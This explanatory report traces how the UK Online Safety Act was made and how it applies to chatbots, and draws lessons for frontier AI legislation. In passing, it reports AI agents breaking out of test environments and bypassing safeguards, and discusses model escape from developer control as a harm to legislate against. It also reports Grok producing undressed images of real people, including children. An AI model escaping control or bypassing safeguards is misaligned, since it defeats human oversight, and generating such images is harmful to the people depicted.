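# Lessons from the UK Online Safety Act for frontier AI legislation

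## What the Online Safety Act is and how it was made

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a United Kingdom law that makes online companies responsible for protecting their users, especially children. It covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and platforms where users post content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act became law six years after it was first proposed, and its last duties will not take effect until 2027.

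The UK has no equivalent law for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Some MPs and peers want one, and some of them want it to place a legal duty to prevent harm on developers, the companies that train these models. The drafters of such a law will have to decide which harms and which companies it covers, how to word the duty, and how much detail to leave to a regulator. The drafters of the Online Safety Act had to answer the same questions, and evidence about the effects of their decisions is now emerging. People disagree about whether the Act's problems come from its design or from how Ofcom and successive governments have implemented it.

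### What the Act requires of companies

The Act applies to three kinds of service: user-to-user services, search engines and sites that publish their own pornographic material. User-to-user services let people post content or interact with one another. They include social media, video-sharing sites, forums, dating apps, file-sharing sites and instant messaging, according to the government's *Online Safety Act* explainer (2025). Pornography providers' main obligation is to check that visitors are adults. According to the official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the statute has 12 parts, with the central duties on user-to-user and search services in Part 3 and the duties on pornography providers in Part 5.

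Ofcom estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 service providers, according to *The Online Safety Act* by the law firm Bristows. A foreign service has to comply if it has a significant number of UK users, if it targets the UK market, or if people in the UK can access it and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

For a platform or a search engine, compliance starts with a risk assessment. The company must work out how people might use its service to commit crimes such as fraud, terrorism or child sexual abuse, and how the service's design, including the algorithms that choose what users see, might spread illegal content. Existing services had until 16 March 2025 to finish this assessment. The company must also judge whether children are likely to use the service. If they are, it must also assess the risk from content that is lawful but harmful to children, such as pornography,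 encouragement of self-harm or eating disorders, bullying, and dangerous stunts.

Once a company has identified the risks, the Act requires it to take proportionate measures to reduce them. These measures should match the level of risk and the company's size and capacity, so a small forum with few features does not have to do everything that the largest platforms do.

Companies cannot easily tell from the statute alone how much they must do to comply. Ofcom's codes of practice help by listing measures that companies can take to meet their legal duties. For example, its code on illegal content recommends that services with a high risk of grooming block strangers from sending direct messages to child accounts by default. Following a code is voluntary, but if a company adopts the measures that apply to it, the law treats it as having met the relevant duty. A company may use its own methods instead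 if it keeps a written record of what it did and why that satisfies the duty, though Ofcom may decide that it does not.

Ofcom can fine a company that breaches its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Online Safety Act compliance guide for providers of online services* (2024). The percentage is the greater amount once revenue passes £180 million, so it sets the maximum fine for the big platforms. Prosecutors can also charge senior managers who fail to ensure that their company answers Ofcom's requests for information. In the most extreme cases Ofcom can ask a court for a business disruption measure, an order that cuts a service off from payments, advertising or UK users.

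Ofcom's *Online safety rules* describes the regulator's job as improving the systems that companies use to prevent harm, and says that Ofcom does not require them to take down particular images, videos or accounts. Companies must still remove illegal content once they know about it, and Ofcom examines whether they have a working process for doing so.

The Act places extra duties on the largest user-to-user services, known as Category 1 services. For example, they must enforce their own terms of service consistently and offer adults tools to filter certain kinds of lawful content. The Act also created several criminal offences, including cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm, which came into effect on 31 January 2024. These offences apply to the person who sends the material and have little to do with how the UK might regulate AI developers.

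### From Green Paper to enforcement

The Act's central idea, that social media companies should owe a duty of care, came from outside government. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former adviser to Tony Blair, argued for it in a series of blog posts published through the charity Carnegie UK in 2018. According to the University of Essex's *Tackling online harms*, they made their first notes on the back of a sandwich packet.

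A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect others from foreseeable harm. Employers owe one to their staff, and shops owe one to customers who might slip on a wet floor. Courts usually decide what the duty requires after someone has been hurt and has sued. Woods and Perrin wanted Parliament to write the duty into statute and empower a regulator, independent of government, to enforce it without waiting for someone to be hurt and sue. Carnegie UK's *Online Harms And A Statutory Duty Of Care (archive)* explains that a company would assess the risk of harm arising from its systems and then design and run them more safely, which differs from regulating content item by item. The *Daily Telegraph* campaigned for the idea, Labour took it up, and the Conservative government made it official policy in 2019.

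The final law still uses the phrase, but in the plural. Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes "duties of care", with one chapter for user-to-user services and another for search services.

Before introducing a bill, the UK government often publishes a Green Paper, which presents early ideas and invites comment, and then a White Paper, which sets out what ministers intend to do. Occasionally, ministers also publish a draft bill so that a parliamentary committee can examine the wording before the formal legislative process starts.

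The formal process begins when a minister introduces the bill in one of Parliament's two chambers, the elected House of Commons or the unelected House of Lords. Members debate the general principle at second reading. A committee then goes through the text line by line, the whole chamber considers further amendments at report stage, and members hold a final debate at third reading. The other chamber then repeats these stages. If the two disagree, the bill goes back and forth until they agree on a single text. The monarch then grants Royal Assent, which is a formality, and the bill becomes an Act.

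The Online Safety Act went through every one of these stages, including the optional ones:

- October 2017: the government published a Green Paper, the *Internet Safety Strategy*, whose proposals for social media companies included a voluntary code of practice and a levy.
- April 2019: the *Online Harms White Paper* replaced the voluntary approach with a plan for a statutory duty of care and an independent regulator.
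- May 2021: ministers published a draft Online Safety Bill, which a joint committee of MPs and peers then examined.
- 17 March 2022: the government introduced a revised Bill in the House of Commons.
- 26 October 2023: the Bill received Royal Assent.
- 17 March 2025: the illegal content duties came into force, and Ofcom gained the power to enforce them.
- 25 July 2025: the children's safety duties began to apply, one day after the deadline that Bristows gives for children's risk assessments.

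Consultation, drafting and redrafting took up nearly four and a half of those six years, and the list of harms that ministers hoped to deal with kept growing. Parliament then considered the Bill for 19 months. Ofcom could first enforce the duties on illegal content almost 17 months after Royal Assent, and the protections for children, which ministers had presented as central to the project, came four months later. An AI bill on the same timetable, starting with a first consultation in early 2027, would produce its first enforceable duties in the middle of 2034.

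### What Parliament left for later

Much of the delay after Royal Assent came from the kind of law Parliament had passed. An Act of Parliament is primary legislation. MPs and peers can propose changes to any line of it, and it takes effect only if both chambers agree the text, except in rare cases where the Commons can override the Lords. Secondary legislation consists of rules that someone else, usually a minister, makes under powers granted by an Act. Parliament has little or no chance to amend these rules. In practice it can accept or reject them, and it very rarely rejects them.

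Secondary legislation is useful because it is quick. Ministers can use it to update a technical threshold without spending months on a new bill. It also lets a government pass an Act before deciding what some of the provisions will mean.

The Online Safety Act left several details to later regulations. It created categories of service with extra duties but left ministers to set the size at which a platform would enter each category. The regulations setting those thresholds came into force on 27 February 2025, sixteen months after Royal Assent (HSF Kramer, *Key online safety measures and status*, 2025). The Act also caps fines at a share of "qualifying worldwide revenue", but the regulations on how to calculate that figure did not come into force until 8 October 2025, more than six months after Ofcom became able to enforce the illegal content duties. The Act itself took effect in stages, and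 the government's explainer lists four sets of commencement regulations, which bring different sections of an Act into force.

Ofcom's codes contain much of the practical detail, though they are neither primary nor secondary legislation. Ofcom has to consult the public on a draft, and the finished code has to go to Parliament before it takes effect.

A statute that sets duties and powers in outline and leaves the detail to ministers or a regulator is called a framework law or, by critics, skeleton legislation. The Online Safety Act largely fits this description, although Parliament wrote some of the detail itself. The Act lists the priority offences that companies must guard against and the categories of content that platforms must keep away from children. It is least specific about what companies must do to meet their duties, which is likely to be the hardest part of AI legislation to write.

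### Frontier AI in December 2026

When the House of Lords debated superintelligent AI (AI that would exceed human intellectual ability), the minister cited the Online Safety Act as an example of the government stepping in where it needed to. Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange.

An AI bill would pass through the same Parliament as the Online Safety Act, and the civil servants drafting it would have the same tools. Some of the companies are also the same. Google, which runs YouTube and the country's dominant search engine, trains the Gemini models, and Meta develops AI alongside Facebook and Instagram. In both fields, technology changes faster than Parliament legislates. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after ministers had introduced the Online Safety Bill. Two years later, Ofcom had to write an open letter to companies about generative AI and chatbots under an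 Act designed with social media in mind. The comparison is weaker in other respects. AI developers build the system that might cause harm, while platforms mostly carry what their users post, and several leading developers, including Anthropic, have never run a social network.

The UK currently has a government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before and after their release. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). Ofcom can demand information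 from a platform, and the platform's managers can be prosecuted if they refuse, but AISI has no regulatory powers and sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Narayan told MPs in October 2026 that the government had spent the preceding weeks working with the AI companies and the US government to retain AISI's access to models before release, and that its scientists were now evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

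The UK therefore entered December 2026 with expert but voluntary testing and no statute on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, but as Rough notes, the government has not legislated for it. Two parliamentary committees have called for legislation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), recommended a package that includes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Ministers have resisted. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said in the autumn he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The government wants to seek international agreement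 first, through its presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has argued that a domestic law could not slow the most advanced AI, as *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported on 6 December. The government has proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that should help it to understand how AI cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the detail will follow in secondary legislation.

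## Deciding which harms the law covers

Ministers have to decide which harms a law will cover before drafters can word a duty to prevent them. For the Online Safety Act, that question stayed open for most of the six years it took to develop the law. Ministers first excluded online fraud, then later included it. They also dropped the most disputed duty, which concerned lawful content seen by adults.

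### From 23 harms to 241 sections

The UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019 included a table, reproduced in the Open Rights Group's *Online Harms white paper*, that sorted 23 harms in scope into three groups. Thirteen had what ministers called a clear definition, and most of these were crimes, such as child sexual abuse, terrorism and the sale of illegal drugs. Eight had "a less clear definition". The law firm Mills & Reeve lists them as cyberbullying and trolling, extremist content, coercive behaviour, intimidation, disinformation, violent content, advocacy of self-harm and the promotion of female genital mutilation. The other two concerned children's exposure to material that is legal for adults, including pornography.

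Ministers offered an initial list of harms instead of defining harm itself, as Bird & Bird's *The Online Harms White Paper* noted. They excluded a few subjects, such as hacking and breaches of data protection law, but described the list as neither exhaustive nor fixed so that the regulator could respond to new dangers. According to the book chapter *Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments*, the range of harms, from threats to national security to injuries to individuals, left the basis for government action unclear.

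Lorna Woods and William Perrin, who had proposed the duty of care, warned in 2018 that harmful content was the wrong starting point for a law about how companies run their systems. They were still forgiving of the government's White Paper. In *The Online Harms White Paper*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) wrote that nobody could expect perfection from a document with so broad a scope, and that parts of it read more like a Green Paper.

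The legislation grew at each stage:

| Text | Date | Clauses or sections |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Online Safety Bill | May 2021 | 141 |
| Bill as introduced | March 2022 | 194 |
| Online Safety Act | October 2023 | 241 |

The draft was about 140 pages long, and the two later texts were each over 200. These figures overstate the growth in the number of harms, because some of the added text made the law more precise. For example, the draft left ministers to name most of the crimes that platforms would have to guard against, while the 2022 Bill listed them in a schedule that MPs could read and amend.

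### The additions ministers found hard to refuse

Ministers changed their minds about fraud twice. In December 2020 they said the law would leave it out. Five months later, the draft Bill covered scams that users posted themselves, such as fake romances, but not scams in paid adverts, so a fraudster could avoid the new rules by buying an advert. The consumer group Which?, the banks, the Financial Conduct Authority and Martin Lewis, a consumer finance journalist whose face scammers had used in fake adverts, all pressed ministers to cover paid adverts too.

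Several witnesses made the same complaint to the joint committee examining the draft. *Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments* explains why the complaint was persuasive. Scam adverts had multiplied during the pandemic, and if neither the state nor the platforms stopped them, consumers had to protect themselves, although the committee had ample evidence that people could not reliably spot the scams. Fraud was also the most common crime in England and Wales, and the platforms earned money from the adverts. The 2022 Bill required the largest platforms and search engines to tackle fraudulent advertising.

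The draft had a similar gap for pornography. It covered only services that carry users' posts, so it left out commercial sites that publish their own films. Parliament had voted for compulsory age checks in the Digital Economy Act 2017, but ministers abandoned them in October 2019 and promised to achieve the same aim through the online harms law. Children's charities objected to the gap. *Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments* notes that research the government relied on had found that about 51% of children aged 11 to 13 had seen pornography. After their earlier promise, ministers would have found it hard to defend a child protection law that exempted commercial pornography, and they added the sites in February 2022.

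The new communications offences came from the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms. In July 2021, after reviewing the subject, it proposed several new crimes, including cyberflashing and sending knowingly false messages intended to cause harm. Ministers had asked for this advice and would have had to reject it to leave the offences out. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group opposed to the government's plans, pointed out that the Law Commission had previously described communications law as already expansive and flexible enough to cover online abuse.

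All of this was in the Bill when ministers introduced it. Smaller additions followed as it went through Parliament. The Epilepsy Society successfully campaigned for a new offence of sending flashing images to people with epilepsy, after trolls targeted a boy called Zach Eagling. Ministers also agreed to add animal cruelty and the promotion of illegal Channel crossings to the crimes that platforms must guard against.

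### The "legal but harmful" duties

Most of the White Paper's less clearly defined harms involved speech that is often lawful. A person who praises extreme dieting or spreads a false rumour about a vaccine usually commits no crime. This material became known as "legal but harmful", and the draft Bill required the largest platforms to address it even when only adults would see it.

The draft's test was whether content posed a material risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on an adult "of ordinary sensibilities". A platform would have had to assess that risk and explain in its terms of service how it dealt with such content, but it would not have had to remove any of it. Under the 2022 version, a platform could take down a given type of content, restrict access to it, stop recommending it or leave it alone, as long as it published its policy and applied it consistently.

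Ministers planned to name the types of content in secondary legislation after the Bill passed. MPs therefore had to debate the duty without knowing exactly what it covered. In July 2022 the Culture Secretary, Nadine Dorries, published an indicative list, which included abuse and harassment, the promotion of self-harm and eating disorders, and dangerous false claims about health.

Opponents doubted that platforms would often use their freedom to leave content up. They argued that a company facing a heavy fine would remove anything doubtful, and that a future minister could add to the list for political reasons. David Davis, a Conservative former minister, called the Bill a censor's charter. Kemi Badenoch, then running for the party leadership, said that Parliament should not legislate for hurt feelings.

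Two parliamentary committees had already objected. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued in July 2021 that Parliament should define and criminalise any type of content that was seriously harmful. That December, the joint committee on the draft Bill recommended replacing the clause with a duty tied to harms that the law already recognised.

Supporters of the duties replied that platforms already removed a lot of lawful content, under rules they applied inconsistently and rarely explained. The Bill would have made them state those rules and keep to them. Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, added that material encouraging self-harm remains dangerous to readers after they turn 18.

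The government gave way on 28 November 2022, after two changes of prime minister and with many of its own MPs against the duties. Culture Secretary Michelle Donelan announced that the government would drop the adult duties and a proposed offence of sending messages likely to cause serious distress. It would replace them with what she called a triple shield, which would require platforms to remove illegal content, enforce the bans in their own terms of service, and give adults tools to filter out certain lawful material. The last two requirements became the extra duties on Category 1 services.

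The replacement was more precise than the original because the Act itself lists the kinds of content that the filtering tools must cover: material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and abuse or incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Ministers could have offered MPs such a list in 2021. It would not have satisfied everyone, but opponents could have argued about what was on it instead of what a later minister might put there.

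The Act kept an open-ended test for children. Beyond the categories it names, platforms must also deal with any other kind of content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. This wording closely resembles the test for adults that caused so much trouble, but it passed with far less resistance because few politicians wanted to defend a child's right to see harmful material.

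Removing the adult duties also left disinformation largely outside the law. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the riots that followed the Southport murders in the summer of 2024 and reported that the Act, even fully in force, would have made little difference to the misleading content behind the violence. People who opposed the duties can reply that Parliament had good reason to keep the state from regulating lawful speech, but they have to accept that the Act therefore does little about such content.

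### Why campaigns gather around a broad bill

*AI rules cannot mimic the chaos of trying to legislate*, by Dom Hallas, argued that once ministers call something the "Online Safety Bill", politicians and interest groups will expect it to deal with whatever worries them online. Hallas, who then ran the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for technology start-ups, recalled demands for the bill to cover everything from ticket touting to photoshop. He added that nobody had expected a single piece of regulation to solve every safety problem that came with the car. He also thought that ministers could not rid the world of something harmful without agreement on what "harmful" meant.

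Hallas spoke for companies that tend to prefer light regulation, but parliamentary procedure supports part of his account. MPs and peers can amend a bill only within its scope, which depends on what the bill already does. The long title, a formal sentence at the front describing the bill's contents, is a guide to that scope. The Online Safety Bill's long title referred to Ofcom's regulation of "certain internet services" and to communications offences but named no harm, so an MP with a grievance about social media could usually write an amendment that was within scope.

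The campaigners acted reasonably. Governments rarely legislate twice on the same subject in one parliament, so a group that misses one bill may wait years for the next. Children's charities had watched ministers pass a law on age checks and then drop it, so they had little reason to trust a promise of future legislation.

The same has already happened with AI. In 2025, peers led by Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords, delayed the Data (Use and Access) Bill for weeks to try to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. The Bill dealt mainly with things like digital identity checks and sharing customer data, but it was the most relevant bill available. An AI bill would give the creative industries a much better opportunity to press for this.

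Some of the additions were useful, though. The changes on advertising and pornography closed loopholes in a scheme that Parliament was going to create anyway, and they gave Ofcom defined targets.

The "legal but harmful" duties differed from the subjects added to the Bill, such as fraudulent adverts, mainly in being harder to define. People know roughly what a fraudulent advert is, and the criminal law provides the detail. No similar body of law told a platform which lawful posts would harm an adult of ordinary sensibilities. The added subjects made the Bill longer and slowed its passage, but ministers came closest to losing it over the "legal but harmful" duties.

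### A wide AI bill and a narrow one

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI law at least as broad as the Online Safety Act. Its September 2026 report has 233 paragraphs and 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee's examples of harm include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and Minority Ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause, and cameras that scan faces in public without consent.

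The bill proposed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) would sort AI systems by risk. Tools for shopping or planning a party would face light requirements, while systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence, with duties that depend on their role and the severity of the risk. The bill would also include transparency rules, stronger safeguards for automated decisions, and a single regulator with power to punish wrongdoing.

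The committee suggests an outright ban on subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. The same bill would also prohibit very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including because they could evade effective human control.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has a serious argument for this breadth. Existing laws mostly apply when an organisation uses an AI system, so they place responsibility on an employer or a police force that may have had no part in building it. The committee found that large developers can pass liability on to these deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the danger. After taking evidence for more than a year, from over 70 written submissions and ten hearings, it concluded that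 the gaps exist in many sectors. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer similarly asked the government to consider regulating AI when it is developed as well as when it is used (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

*Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and academics at Oxford and Cambridge, argues for a narrow bill. It was written when Labour was preparing a bill to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The paper recommends that a first bill concentrate on the risks to public safety from frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its binding duties would apply to well-resourced developers of highly capable systems, and developers with few resources would at first be exempt.

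The paper leaves bias, privacy and misinformation to existing regulators, who would get more money, expertise and powers. It also warns ministers against the title "AI bill", which would imply action on every kind of AI risk, and suggests "frontier-AI safety bill" or "AISI bill" instead. Hallas had made much the same point about the Online Safety Bill a year earlier.

A narrow bill does not help someone whom a recruitment algorithm has unfairly rejected. The Tony Blair Institute accepted this, and said ministers could justify such a bill only if they also funded other regulators and set a timetable for closing the remaining gaps. That condition is the weakest part of the plan, because Labour did not introduce even the narrow bill, and campaigners who know the history of age checks will want a stronger commitment than a timetable.

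The boundary is also somewhat unclear because, as the institute pointed out, many risks depend on how people combine a model with other software and what they use it for. The institute therefore wanted the bill to cover monitoring and incident reporting after release, which could mean it applies to companies other than the developer.

The wide bill leaves out far fewer harms but postpones many decisions. The human rights committee would settle the exact list of banned practices after a public consultation. According to Rijo, the committee also prefers to put broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes of practice. Parliament would then debate prohibitions before it knew exactly what they covered, as it did with "legal but harmful". The ban on superintelligence would need particular care because lawyers could argue about whether some existing models show a "capacity to evade effective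 human control". As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November, AI agents have already broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

A wide bill would also face more opponents. Police forces would defend facial recognition, employers and retailers would object to new duties on ordinary software, and developers would fight prior approval. If the bill covered misinformation or what chatbots may say to adults, the free speech campaign of 2022 would start again. A narrow bill's likely opponents are a few developers, although they are rich and can threaten to withhold products from the UK. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the institute's paper, but the institute made clear that contributing did not mean endorsing every point. Their involvement suggests that some companies would negotiate over a narrow bill.

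A broad bill also attracts more allies. Unions, privacy groups and children's charities would have reason to fight for the human rights committee's bill, but little reason to spend time on one about biological weapons. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that legislators disagree about which kind of harm matters more. Some want to prevent a future catastrophe, while others point to damage AI has already done, including a false intelligence report that could have escalated into war.

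Events since 2024 have strengthened the case for starting with the gravest risks. In 2024, the institute judged that frontier systems posed limited cyber and biological dangers. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But a narrow bill can still be too weak, and because the institute saw little danger, it recommended lighter rules than ministers might choose now.

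Judging by the Online Safety Act, a narrow bill is the safer first step, provided that ministers schedule parliamentary time for separate legislation on discrimination and privacy. If they do not intend to, the human rights committee is right to ask for everything at once.

### Keeping a bill within limits

A narrow long title would help limit amendments that widen the bill. If it referred to "severe risks to public safety from the most capable general-purpose AI models", an amendment about emotion-reading software in offices would probably fall outside the bill's scope. But the rules on scope apply only once a bill is before Parliament. Ministers added fraudulent adverts, pornography sites and the first communications offences to the Online Safety Bill before they introduced it, so no long title could have prevented those additions.

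A purpose clause in a bill sets out for courts and the regulator what the law is for. The Online Safety Act gained one only in the summer of 2023, a few months before it became law, after peers pressed for it. The Act's stated general purpose is to make regulated internet services safer for people in the UK. That may help a judge interpret an unclear duty, but it is broad enough to cover almost any online cause. An AI bill would need a purpose clause from the start that names the dangers the bill addresses.

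The tightest limit would be a closed list of severe harms, which could be modelled on California's 2025 frontier AI law. That law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed events, such as a model giving expert help with a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a UK law used a similar list, an MP who wanted to add copyright or workplace surveillance would have to change the definition openly.

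A closed list can miss unforeseen dangers, so drafters usually let ministers extend it. The Online Safety Act lets them add priority offences by regulation, and they have since added cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm. Parliament had already defined both as crimes. Ministers adding new AI harms would have no such definitions to rely on, which could revive the suspicion that defeated the "legal but harmful" duties. Parliament could require ministers to publish AISI's advice and win a vote in both chambers before adding a harm.

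The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists missing definitions first among the ten gaps it found in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The country has not decided which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much. The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to make that decision, with advice from researchers and industry. At present, developers largely make it themselves. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and each company chooses its own.

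The committee recommends targeted laws for known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention, rather than relying on a single bill. It also asks the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. Campaigners on privacy and discrimination could then pursue their causes through other measures, an alternative the Online Safety Bill never gave them.

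The Tony Blair Institute sensibly wanted to keep technical thresholds, such as the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law, out of the statute because they become outdated quickly. Definitions of unacceptable harm are more durable. A rule that AI must not help anyone cause mass deaths would not need revising each time a new model appears. Parliament can decide which outcomes it will not tolerate and leave specialists to work out how to test for them.

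Loss of control is the hardest case. Burnham's first principle for AI, announced at the same hearing in November, is that people must be able to tell when a system is going wrong and intervene. AISI had just warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. If the statute listed only deaths and financial losses, a developer might argue that a model that escaped its test environment without doing damage had caused no harm under the law. Drafters would have to list escape itself as a harm and specify how serious an escape must be to count.

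## Deciding which companies the law covers

Under the Online Safety Act, whether a company must prevent the harms named in the Act depends on how its service works. There are definitions for social networks, search engines and pornography sites but none for chatbots, so the Act covers a chatbot only if it has a feature that one of those definitions describes.

### Four chatbots and the Act's definitions

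A user-to-user service lets users come across content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The Act's main duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to both.

In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained how these definitions apply to AI in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Ofcom wrote it after a teenager in the United States died, having become attached to a chatbot that played a character from Game of Thrones. Users of another platform had also created chatbots that imitated dead children, including Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager.

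The Act's coverage is easiest to establish for a chatbot inside a social network. xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on X, where other users can see the pictures it posts. The Act treats these pictures as user-generated content, so X has the same duties towards them as towards photographs that people upload. Those duties apply whether a user makes a picture with the platform's own tool or brings it from elsewhere.

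Chatbots that search the web are harder to classify. Ofcom considers a tool that offers live results from several websites to be a search service, which would bring in ChatGPT and most of its rivals. But the duties cover only "search content", meaning what people encounter in or through search results. Rei-Anderson (2026) pointed out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that text the model writes by itself falls outside that definition. Even the web pages it finds may fall outside, because the Act defines search results as a response to a request "made by the user", and here the chatbot makes the request. The company would then run a regulated service, but the duties would not cover most of its output. The regulatory news service MLex reported that Ofcom had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a grey area.

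On sites such as Character.AI, users design characters and publish them for other people to talk to. Ofcom wrote in 2024 that such a site is a user-to-user service and that anything a user-made character produces is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson accepted the first claim but doubted the second, because user-generated content has to be something that another user may encounter on the service, and conversations with a character normally stay private. On that reading, the law covers the character's public profile but not what the character writes to a child in a private chat. Ofcom moved towards this reading in February 2026, when it stated that one-to-one exchanges with a chatbot that involve no searching or sharing are outside the main safety duties. It did not say how that fits with its earlier position on characters.

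The fourth chatbot talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and cannot make pornography. The Act does not apply to it, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirmed. If it could make pornography, the Act would require its provider only to check users' ages.

These distinctions have little to do with how dangerous a chatbot is. A developer could take its chatbot out of the search category by switching off web search, but users would still have the same model, probably with less accurate answers. The rules also left people unsure of the law for a long time. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) quoted a campaigner, Burrows, complaining five months after the open letter that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties.

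### Grok and the limits of Ofcom's powers

Ministers knew about the gap before it caused a scandal. In December 2025 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI tools, and the government was considering tougher rules, according to CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025).

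Weeks later, reports spread that people were using Grok's account on X to create and share undressed images of real people, including children. On 5 January 2026, Ofcom gave X four days to explain how it was protecting UK users. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation. It would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, and reassessed it before making significant changes to the service. It would also examine whether X had acted to stop people seeing intimate images and child abuse material, removed them quickly, and protected children, including through age checks for pornography. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

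Grok is also available as a standalone service from xAI, where the same request could produce the same picture. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, including sexual images of children, because the user was dealing only with the chatbot. It could investigate only whether xAI had proper age checks to stop children from making pornography with Grok.

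Other laws covered part of the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI that day, planning to examine how xAI had developed Grok as well as how people used it. On 6 February it also became a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. That offence applies to the person making the request, while the data protection investigation depends on whether the companies misused personal data. Neither law puts a general duty on xAI to stop its model from producing illegal material.

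Ofcom's investigation into X was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts with no proof of age could, in certain circumstances, reach pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. The fault was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside X's duties to protect children, without making any findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before a final decision. It promised another update before the end of the year.

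### New powers, but no chatbot rules yet

The government promised in February to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. It had no online safety bill before Parliament, so it added powers to two bills that Parliament was already considering. Both became law at the end of April, and ministers can now rewrite parts of the Act through secondary legislation.

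The first power, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lets ministers impose the illegal content duties, or similar ones, on any "AI service", which means any internet service capable of generating AI content, even if little of its content is AI-generated. Ministers can also extend the rules on fraudulent adverts and on reporting child abuse material, and give Ofcom the same powers to demand information and issue fines that it has over platforms.

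This definition no longer depends on sharing or searching, so it would cover important products that the old definitions left out, such as standalone Grok. It would also cover many unimportant ones, such as a photo editor with one AI button or a shop with an automated assistant. Parliament dealt with that by letting ministers exempt some kinds of service and set different rules for others, so what the definition covers in practice will depend on the regulations.

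More importantly, the power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist the priority offences listed in the Online Safety Act. In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), Lorna Woods, who helped devise the original duty of care, said that an amendment about chatbots had to concern illegal activity to fit within the scope of the Crime and Policing Bill. Many of the problems with chatbots instead involve mental health and addiction, so Woods called the result "a partial solution."

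The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 covers some of the services that the Online Safety Act leaves out, but only for children. Its part on *Online safety etc* lets ministers require providers of "specified internet services" to keep children out, or to restrict particular features by age, time of day or hours of use. Because ministers choose the services, they can include a chatbot whether or not it counts as a search engine. The UK government has promised to become the first in the world to ban sexualised AI chatbots for under-18s.

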